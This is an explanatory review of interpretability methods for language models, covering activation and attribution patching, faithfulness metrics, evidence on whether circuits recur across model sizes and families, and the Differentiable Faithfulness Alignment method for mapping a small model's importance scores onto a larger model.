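# Transferring interpretability findings from small to large language models by learned alignment

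## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to carry one to a larger model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers look for the internal parts behind a given behaviour and test whether those parts cause it. Each finding is specific to one model. If a researcher finds the parts of a small language model that pick the right name to finish a sentence, they usually have to start the search again in the next larger model of the same family, because it has more parts and a wider internal representation.

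Some researchers try to avoid repeating the work by learning a map between the two models, so that a finding in the small one (the source model) predicts something about the large one (the target model). In a recent method of this kind, Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA), Shao, Cohen and colleagues train a matrix that turns importance scores for the source model's parts into importance scores for the target's (*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, 2026).

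### Components, connections and circuits

Most large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer's work in two steps, leaving out normalisation:

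x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. A head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, reads a vector from each, transforms it, and adds the weighted sum to the stream. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, which Zhang and colleagues call a feed-forward network) applies a nonlinear transformation to each position separately. Every component adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. We can therefore ask how much any one of them contributed.

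A component, or node, is one attention head or one MLP block. The three Llama-3 models that Shao and colleagues use, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, have 528, 700 and 1,056 components. Their Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, have 360, 364 and 612. Since all components share one stream, an early head's output becomes part of the input to every later component. Each pair of an earlier and a later component is a connection, or edge.

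A circuit is a set of components, with or without the edges between them, that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Researchers who include edges can trace how information flows from the prompt to the answer. Shao and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a selected set of nodes without edges. Their circuits are coarser because the nodes may not form a connected path.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

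The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A model processing this sentence has to do much more than choose between Mary and John. For example, it has to recognize that the text is English and that a name should come next. *How to Think About Activation Patching* pictures a model as a huge number of circuits, many of which are active on any one input.

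To isolate the circuit, researchers pair the sentence (the clean prompt) with a corrupted prompt that keeps the structure and changes only the relevant information. The standard pairs come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a shared set of tasks and metrics for comparing methods. For circuits in this task, *MIB* replaces the second "John" with a third name, Bob, so that Bob gives the apple and neither Mary nor John is the correct answer. Any difference inside the model between the two runs has to do with the repeated name.

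The choice of corrupted prompt partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the resulting circuit is for preferring the right name to a random name, which differs from producing the right name.

Researchers also need to measure how well the model is doing. A convenient metric here, m, is the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", where a logit is the raw score that a model gives to a candidate next token.

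Activation patching first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every component's activation, the vector it writes to the stream. It then runs the model on the clean prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the stored one, lets the rest of the computation continue, and records how far m falls. A large fall means that the component carried information the corruption had removed. It repeats the second run for each component.

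The procedure takes a lot of compute. With n prompts and k components, it needs on the order of n × k forward passes (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025). For 1,000 prompts and the 1,056 components of the largest Llama model, that is over a million runs, and patching edges multiplies the number again. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week to run. They report exact edge patching for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, but not for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 or the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

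### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut. Instead of making each swap, estimate its effect from the slope of m at the clean activation. This is a first-order Taylor approximation:

importance ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient of m

The gradient is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. Activations are vectors, so one multiplies entry by entry and adds the products. Two forward passes (one per prompt) and one backward pass give every component's score, however many there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges and found that it beat the existing automated methods, which relied on exact patching.

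A toy model with two components shows where the estimate works and where it fails. The first component writes a single number a, the second writes a single number b, and m = 3a + b². On the clean prompt, a = 2 and b = 3, so m = 15. On the corrupted prompt, a and b are both 1.

| Component | Clean | Corrupted | Gradient at the clean value | Estimated effect | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
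| First (a) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Second (b) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 15 − 7 = 8 |

For the first component, m is a straight line and the estimate is exact. For the second, m is a curve that is steeper at the clean value than at the corrupted one, and the estimate is 50% too large.

Integrated gradients correct this kind of error by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted value and the clean one, instead of using the slope at one end. For the second component, the slope runs from 2 to 6, with a mean of 4, and 2 × 4 gives the true value of 8. The "inputs" version steps between the corrupted and clean token embeddings and lets the model compute everything above them, so one sweep serves all components. The "activations" version steps between the components' own corrupted and clean activations, and has to do so separately for each layer. With the five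 steps that Mueller and colleagues use, a 30-layer model needs about 5 passes for the first version and 150 for the second. Shao and colleagues run all three procedures at node level, under the names NAP (node attribution patching), NAP-IG-Inputs and NAP-IG-Activations.

How closely attribution patching matches exact patching varies widely. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the two on MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large and found a correlation of 0.006. Their variant, which replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different backward rule, reached 0.956 with the same amount of compute. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, plain attribution patching had a correlation of 0.946 with exact patching in one model. In another model, for one type of change to the input, it predicted the largest positive effect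 where exact patching gave a negative one. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe two types of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components.

Exact patching also tests one component at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when several components change together. In an example from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), a head puts weight 0.5 on each of two positions that hold the same value. Removing either attention score shifts the head's weight to the other position and leaves the output unchanged, but removing both changes the output. Patching the attention scores one at a time would therefore assign each an effect of zero.

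This may be partly why exact edge patching doesn't always score highest in MIB. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it scores 1.21 on CPR, the benchmark's measure of circuit quality (higher is better), while edge attribution patching with the "inputs" version of integrated gradients scores 1.63. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, so the two methods weren't tested under equal conditions. Still, scoring each component accurately doesn't guarantee a good circuit, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) repeats this caution about its own, more accurate estimates.

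### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

So researchers test the set as a set. They rank the components by score, keep the top ones at their clean activations, give all the others their corrupted activations, and measure m again. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that survives:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component corrupted. If the whole model reaches a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, then f = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The value can exceed 1 because some components reduce the logit difference, and a circuit that leaves them out can give "Mary" a larger lead than the full model does.

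A single value of f depends on how large a circuit one allows, and a method could look good at one size and bad at another. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and take an area. They define two metrics, with k as the fraction of the model in the circuit:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under f as k goes from 0 to 1. Higher is better.
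- CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between f and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

CPR rewards a circuit for including the components that help performance, while CMD rewards it for matching the full model, including the components that hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues therefore build circuits for CPR from the components with the highest scores, and circuits for CMD from those with the largest absolute scores. Shao and colleagues report only CPR.

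CPR has no known ceiling. The best method in MIB reaches 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B and about 1 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B. A useless circuit doesn't score zero, since random scores give a CPR of about 0.25 to 0.32. CPRs from MIB and from Shao and colleagues aren't directly comparable because the two studies measure circuit size differently. In MIB, including a node counts the same as including all its outgoing edges, whereas Shao and colleagues count the proportion of nodes kept.

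Node-level circuits mostly score worse than edge-level ones on MIB, probably because each node takes up so much of the allowed circuit size. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1 8B, attribution with integrated gradients scores 0.42 by node and up to 2.08 by edge. Multiple choice is an exception, where the node score is 1.87 and the same edge method scores 1.05. Shao and colleagues list their restriction to nodes as a limitation.

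### The six tasks

Shao and colleagues take their tasks from MIB, which splits arithmetic and the science questions into two parts each.

| Task | What the model has to do | What changes in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something | A third name replaces the repeated one |
| Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) | Give the letter of an object's colour, which the prompt has already stated | The order of the answers, or the symbols that label them |
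| Addition | Add two numbers of up to two digits | The numbers |
| Subtraction | Subtract one such number from another | The numbers |
| ARC-Easy | Give the letter of the right answer to a grade-school science question | The order of the answers, or the symbols that label them |
| ARC-Challenge | The same, with the harder questions of the set | The order of the answers, or the symbols that label them |

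ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is an existing exam for language models, with questions such as how a tiger gets its stripes. MCQA questions look similar but need no outside knowledge. A typical one states that a box is brown and then asks what colour a box is. MCQA is by far the smallest dataset, with 110 training examples against 34,400 for addition.

A circuit for a task means little if the model can't do the task. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the indirect-object sentences right but at most 10% on any of the other five tasks. Llama-3.1 8B answers 96% of the additions correctly, while Qwen-2.5 0.5B answers 37%. This limits transfer because the source model is the smaller one and so more likely to fail. Qwen-2.5 also splits numbers into single digits, so many arithmetic answers run over several tokens. Mueller and colleagues therefore ran no arithmetic circuits on it.

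### Scores and directions

A learned map between models can transfer two different kinds of finding. One is a list of importance scores, with one score for each component. The 1B Llama model has 528 scores for each task, and they show where in the network the task is computed. The natural test of a transferred list is faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour is preserved by the circuit that the list implies in the target model.

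The other kind concerns what the activations mean. Models often represent a property, such as positive tone, as a direction in activation space, so the further the residual stream lies along that direction, the more of the property is present. A simple classifier called a probe can read the property off this direction. Adding the direction to the stream can change what the model writes, and a vector used this way is called a steering vector. Researchers also look for many directions at once, without naming a property first, by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction. Zhang and colleagues explain that the dictionary is large because models store more features than they have neurons, packing them in as nearly perpendicular directions, so a single neuron can respond to several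 unrelated things. To test a transferred direction, researchers use it in the target model and check whether the probe still reads the property there or the steering vector still has its effect.

Neither kind of finding can be copied directly from one model to another. A list of 528 scores doesn't fit a model with 700 components. Even when the counts are close, as with the 360 and 364 components of the two smaller Qwen models, the fifth head of the tenth layer may do a different job in each, because training doesn't arrange heads in any fixed order.

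The first obstacle to copying a direction into a larger model is width. Larger models usually have a longer residual-stream vector, so a direction from the small model has too few coordinates. The second obstacle is that coordinates in different models don't correspond, even if the widths match. If you rotated a model's entire residual stream and adjusted every component to read and write in the rotated coordinates, the outputs would be exactly the same, setting normalisation aside, but every direction would consist of different numbers. In theory, then, the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to the way Adam, a common training algorithm, rescales each dimension separately. Directions still can't be copied directly, because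 a coordinate that stands out in one model has no labelled counterpart in another.

The correspondence therefore has to be learned from data. DFA learns a correspondence between components, using a matrix with one row for each source component and one column for each target component. For directions, researchers usually start with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset) from one model's activations to the other's.

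### Why not simply analyse the larger model?

Shao and colleagues give two reasons for carrying a circuit over from a small model instead of analyzing the large one directly. The first is that direct analysis takes a lot of compute and must be repeated for every model and task. They note that, with only a few exceptions, circuit work has stayed with models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. They also argue that attribution becomes less reliable as models grow deeper and wider, so analyzing a small model may give a cleaner signal about the large one than analyzing the large one itself.

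The first reason holds when DFA is compared with exact patching, but it is weaker when DFA is compared with attribution patching, which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, even in a large model. DFA saves compute only if it takes less than attribution patching does.

The second reason is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Jafari and colleagues describe attribution patching as noisy in deep, highly nonlinear networks, and the near-zero correlation in GPT-2 Large fits that. But the scores that Shao and colleagues get from direct attribution don't fall steadily with model size. Using NAP-IG-Inputs on the target model itself, they report an average CPR of 0.38 on the 3B Llama model and 0.73 on the 8B. This increase is only weak evidence against the second reason, since CPR has no common ceiling across models and part of the gap may come from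 the models rather than the method. Direct attribution does rather badly on the 3B model, which is also where transfer from a smaller model comes closest to matching it.

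## Do small and large models use the same mechanisms?

A learned map can carry a finding from a small model to a large one only if the two have something in common. Several groups have looked for similarities by analysing models separately and comparing the results. Some report that the same mechanisms recur and others that they don't, partly because they define "the same" differently.

### Three meanings of "the same mechanism"

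Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond. Their components can have the same function, form at the same point in training, sit in similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. For transfer between models of different sizes, three claims matter most, and people often run them together:

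- Same algorithm: both models go through the same steps in the same order.
- Same kind of component: both models have, for example, heads that copy a name from earlier in the prompt.
- Same relative position: the matching components sit at the same fraction of the model's depth, such as two-thirds of the way up.

Induction heads are the best-known case where all three roughly hold. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head helps the model predict "B". First, a previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. The induction head then uses that mark to find the position after the earlier "A" and copies the "B" from there. Trott points out that induction heads appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

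But often only some of the three claims hold, and the one about relative position is usually the first to fail. Trott studied four small models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, from Pythia, a family of open models that share their training data. He used nine training runs of each model, which differed only in their random seed. In every model, attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token formed after about 1,000 training steps. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in the strength of the strongest such head. The head's location in the model varied much more, both between seeds and between sizes. Trott measured only attention weights here, so his result doesn't show what these heads contribute to the output.

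*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) adds causal evidence. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, with a different seed each time, on simple stories and a task that required the model to repeat a code word from earlier in the text. All six models learned the task, but with different heads. One model relied mainly on four heads in the lowest of its eight layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. For the other five, Xu's method picked out heads in the top three layers. In one of those five, the four bottom-layer heads also mattered, so the circuits weren't entirely separate. Still, the important heads varied in location from the bottom layer to the top three without any change in model size, data or architecture.

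### Which of these does a learned map need?

DFA's matrix can link any source component to any target component, so the two don't need to have the same relative position. It also can't use the order of the steps, because a list of scores contains no edges between components.

The matrix does need scores in the two models to rise and fall together across tasks. Suppose one head in the source model and one in the target model both copy names. Both heads score high on every task that involves copying a name, so a few such tasks are enough to link them. When the source head scores high on a new name-copying task, the link predicts that the target head will too. The prediction is wrong if the target model solves the new task without that head.

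A learned map between scores works only if both models have the same kinds of component and use them for the same tasks. This requirement is weaker than having the same algorithm, although two models with different algorithms would usually fail to meet it.

A map between activations requires the property of interest to be present in both models' residual streams at the layers the map connects, whichever heads put it there. Relative position matters more here because researchers have to choose which layers to pair.

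### One family at several sizes

The strongest evidence that small and large models share mechanisms comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training, on four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that it is later than one already given ("The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"). At each checkpoint, they scored the edges of the model's computational graph using attribution patching with integrated gradients, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

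For the indirect-object task, they also worked out the algorithm, which has three steps:

1. Induction heads, joined in most of the models by duplicate-token heads, pick up that a name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to direct later heads away from the repeated name (the S stands for subject).
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

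To test whether larger models follow the same steps, researchers measured how much each step depends on the expected heads. They removed those heads' contribution and divided the effect by the effect of removing everything that could have contributed at that point. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they stayed high in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million-parameter model can't do the task.) The only clear difference was that the 160-million-parameter model doesn't use duplicate-token heads.

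The individual heads were much less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which turns "11" into "12" or "Thursday" into "Friday", lost that role late in training, just as a head six layers higher took it on. The model's performance on the tasks didn't drop, and the algorithm and the kinds of component stayed the same. A learned map fitted to one checkpoint may therefore not suit a later checkpoint of the same model.

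Two further results complicate the idea that a large model is a scaled-up copy of a small one. Larger models tend to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components in the circuit, depending on the task. The same kind of head can also have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 Small, where researchers first described the indirect-object circuit, copy-suppression heads lower performance on the task, but Tigges and colleagues found that they raise it in Pythia. Heads that do the same thing can therefore have a negative importance score in one model and a positive score in another.

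This was good evidence in 2024, but it came from one model family, and the detailed test of the algorithm across model sizes covers only the indirect-object task. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which small models can't solve, may allow more varied algorithms.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had already studied a much larger model in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the correct letter. A component's direct effect is what it adds to the logits itself, excluding its effect through later components. These heads included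 "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output.

The Chinchilla study shows that the methods of circuit analysis work on a large model. It doesn't show that a small model's circuit recurs in a large one, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task and so had no circuit for it to transfer. When the models had to name the letter of the correct answer, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models scored 25% and 26%, where chance is 25%, and the largest scored 68%. Only the largest model beat chance on an artificial version of the task that needed no knowledge.

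Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the small models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a neural network. If so, the model size at which the circuit appears should depend on the training data. Shao and colleagues also use multiple choice as one of their tasks, but the Chinchilla study can't show whether the small models that do solve such questions use anything like Chinchilla's correct-letter heads.

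### A transformer and a Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared two models of about the same size but with different architectures, Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Instead of attention heads, each Mamba layer uses a short convolution to mix a few neighbouring tokens and a running state to carry information about earlier ones. The two models share a training dataset and a tokenizer.

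Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after every layer of a Pythia model and a Mamba model. They then ran a million tokens through both models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most closely. For comparison, they repeated the matching with a second Pythia trained from another seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

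| What Wang and colleagues matched with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a Pythia with another seed | 0.76 |
| Features from new autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

By this measure, changing the architecture reduces similarity barely more than changing the seed does. Matching individual neurons instead of features gave almost no similarity. Matched features also tended to be at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers most often had its match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

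Mamba has no attention heads, but it solves the induction problem with much the same algorithm as a transformer. Its convolution combines "A" with the "B" that follows it, and the model stores the pair in the running state of layer 17. When "A" appears again, the model retrieves the pair. Oddly, Mamba stores the pair one token later than it could.

Most of the near-perfect correlations were between simple features that respond to a single kind of token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Correlations between more complex features mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. Features that respond to the same text may also affect the output differently. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), a later comparison of Mamba with transformers, reports an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with 5% of features transferable.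 The two studies use different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But both may be right, in which case Wang and colleagues showed that their models respond to the same things in the input, but not that the models use them in the same way. Their models are also nearly equal in size, so the study provides no evidence that features carry over from a small model to a large one.

### The same task in different families

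*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) challenges the claim that models share the same kind of component. Xu compared three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. OLMo and OLMoE share a training corpus, which differs from Pythia's.

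All three models score the right name above the wrong one on over 99% of the indirect-object prompts. Xu picked out heads by their attention pattern, replaced their outputs with an average, and measured how accuracy changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | Without previous-token heads | Without name-mover heads | Without S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
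| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different kind of head, and removing the kind that matters most to Pythia improves the other two models. Removing Pythia's previous-token heads doesn't affect its accuracy at completing years, so the large drop in Pythia isn't a sign of general damage. In OLMo and OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers has a much smaller effect than removing the heads that matter most.

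This seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers are central in Pythia. The conflict probably comes partly from method, since Xu chose heads by attention pattern alone, while Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose removal also hurt performance. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia's accuracy fell by 53 points and the model came to prefer the wrong name, which fits the older account. The previous-token heads might be an early step in the same circuit, since induction heads rely on them. But removing the induction heads lowers Pythia's accuracy by only one point, so this can't be the whole explanation.

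Xu tested three more tasks and concluded that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model have the same main kind of head with a similar effect. I think that overstates the differences a little. In one of the tasks, the prompt names the cities where two people live and then asks about one of them. Previous-token heads matter most for this task in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowers performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

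Xu advises researchers to search for the circuit from scratch in each new model instead of transferring it from a known one. The evidence supports this for models from different families, but has little bearing on small and large models from the same family, because the comparison includes no such pair. Xu also cites the Chinchilla study as finding that different models use different heads for the same task, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller Chinchilla models being unable to do the task.

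### Comparing numbers

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared six models that varied in both size and family. They used prompts such as "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and made corrupted prompts by swapping the two numbers. Every model was at least 98% accurate. They patched each head's clean activation into the corrupted run and measured how much of the logit difference this restored.

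| Model | Layers | Layer of the strongest head | Fraction of depth | Share restored by that head | Share restored by the next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 15 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

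The four Qwen models appear to use similar mechanisms, although they come from two generations and differ fourfold in size. In each, one or two heads a little over 60% of the way through the layers have a large effect on the answer. These heads also seem to create the answer themselves. Bhardia and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the two directions in which it varies most, and found that the "yes" and "no" prompts overlapped just before the strongest head's layer and were clearly separated just after it.

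The prompts were already separating by layer 13 in Llama and around layer 18 in Gemma, well before the strongest head in each model. In both, the strongest head appears to pass on or amplify a signal that earlier components have written. Gemma's strongest head sits at almost the same relative depth as the strongest heads in Qwen but has a different function, so relative depth alone can be a poor guide to what a head does.

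Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the circuit is consistent within Qwen but doesn't generalise to other families. The consistency within Qwen is well supported for this one task, but the claim about other families is less certain. A projection onto two directions can miss information that lies along a third, so the answer might also be present earlier in Qwen than it shows. They say that no head in Llama stands out sharply, but its strongest head restores 2.6 times as much as the next one, a bigger gap than in any of the Qwen models.

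### Grouped-query attention and an abrupt change

The design of the attention block may be one reason for such differences. In standard attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and the values are what it reads there. In grouped-query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer places and predicts circuit concentration better than model size does.

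Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped kind, and counted how many heads had to go before a model lost 80% of its performance:

| Task | Pythia 160M / 1.4B / 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B / 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Induction on random tokens | over 20 / 22 / 28 | 2 / 6 / 6 |
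| Recalling facts that the whole family knows | 135 / 50 / 93 | 1 or 8 / 1 / 1 |

(Venkatesh gives both numbers for fact recall in the smallest Qwen model, one in a table and the other in the text. The smallest Pythia model can't do the induction task at all.)

The difference is large, but grouped-query attention may not be the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The fact-recall prompts also had a different format for each family. The counts aren't fully comparable either, because removing one set of shared values in Qwen2.5-1.5B disables six heads at once, whereas each removal in Pythia disables only one. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also use grouped-query attention, yet Bhardia and colleagues describe the number-comparison signal in these models as spread over many heads.

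The results also depend on the measure used. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu found that removing three heads from Pythia 1B did 94% of the damage that removing induction heads could do, whereas Venkatesh had to remove 22 from the slightly larger 1.4B model. Xu's test was hard, and Pythia 1B got only 4% right before any heads were removed.

More important for transfer, fact recall moves abruptly to the bottom of the model between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family. Removing all the attention heads in layer 0, the lowest layer, cuts accuracy on the facts by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B and 93% in the 7B. The most important head for the indirect-object task moves from the top layer of the 0.5B model, layer 23, to layer 0 in both larger models.

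It isn't clear that these layer-0 heads form a circuit for any particular task. Layer 0 processes the input first, so damage there can disrupt every later layer. In Xu's comparison of 1B models, removing five random heads from layer 0 of OLMo cut its accuracy at continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, by 57.5 points on average. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they can't show whether the layer-0 heads are a task-specific bottleneck or whether removing them causes general damage.

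Either way, the change falls between the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen models that Shao and colleagues use. Pairing layers by relative depth would fail badly here, but a learned matrix could still link the small model's top-layer head to the larger model's layer 0. However, if layer 0 matters for every task, the matrix could learn to give it a high score regardless of the small model's scores.

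## How are a small model's importance scores projected into a larger one?

Training DFA changes only the alignment matrix W. Shao and colleagues train W without using correct importance scores for the target model. They use W to predict which target components matter, run the target model with those components mostly intact and the others mostly corrupted, and adjust W according to how far the model's output differs from normal.

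### From source scores to a mask

DFA begins with ordinary attribution on the source model. Shao and colleagues use node attribution patching or one of its two versions with integrated gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) had introduced integrated gradients for edges to find faithful circuits efficiently. Attribution on the source model produces a row vector s with one score for each component. The 1B Llama model has 16 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP block, so s has 528 entries.

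Multiplying s by W gives a predicted score for every target component:

predicted scores = s × W

W has one row for each source component and one column for each target component. Each weight is the amount that one unit of importance in the source component adds to the target component's predicted score, and it can be negative. From the 1B to the 3B Llama model, W has 528 rows and 700 columns, so 369,600 weights. Across the six pairs of models that Shao and colleagues test, the number of weights ranges from 131,040 (Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B) to 739,200 (Llama 3B to 8B).

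Take a toy case with two source components and three target components, and suppose training has produced this matrix:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 4 | −5 |

On some task, attribution gives the source components scores of 0.8 and 0.1. DFA multiplies them by the matrix and then passes each predicted score x through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

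| Target component | Predicted score | Mask value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.4 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.8 × (−2) + 0.1 × 4 = −1.2 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 | 0.38 |

The three values form a soft mask, which controls how much of each target component's normal activity is kept. The same matrix gives a different mask for a different task. If another task had source scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the mask would be about 0.57, 0.97 and 0.01, and target component 2 would now matter most.

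Shao and colleagues turn scores into mask values between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid rather than the more familiar softmax, because a softmax makes the values add up to 1. With a softmax, if ten heads were equally important, none could have a mask value above 0.1, although the model might need all ten fully intact. The sigmoid sets each target component's value independently. A softmax would also make DFA's sparsity penalty useless in training, because the penalty is the average mask value, which would always be 1/700 for 700 components.

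A predicted score of zero gives a mask value of 0.5, so a target component that gets no weight from any source component is only half masked. Because W has no constant offset that could lower all the scores at once, switching a component off requires learning negative weights from source components that are active on the task.

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) had already used soft, differentiable masks to discover circuits in a single language model. In the basic form of this approach, each part of the model has its own trainable mask value, and each new task requires training a new mask. DFA instead computes the mask from the source model's scores, so a trained W can produce a mask for a new task once the source model has been scored on it.

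### Running the target model with the mask

To find out whether the mask is any good, DFA runs the target model twice on a matched pair of prompts. It first runs the clean prompt and stores every component's activation. It then runs the corrupted prompt and replaces each component's activation with a blend:

new activation = mask × clean + (1 − mask) × corrupted

If target component 1 has a clean activation of 5 and a corrupted activation of 1, the blend is 0.92 × 5 + 0.08 × 1 = 4.68. Ordinary patching would give the component either 5 or 1. With the blend, a small change in a weight of W can produce a small change in the model's output, which gradient descent requires.

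The "corrupted" activation in this formula is whatever the component computes during the second run, after DFA has blended the components before it, rather than a stored value. This makes a large difference when one component passes on another's signal. Suppose target component 2 doubles what component 1 writes. Its clean activation is 10, and in an untouched corrupted run it would be 2. In the blended run, it receives 4.67 and computes 9.33. DFA then uses component 2's mask value of 0.23 to mix in a little of the stored clean value, which gives 9.49. With a stored corrupted value of 2, the blend would have been only 3.85.

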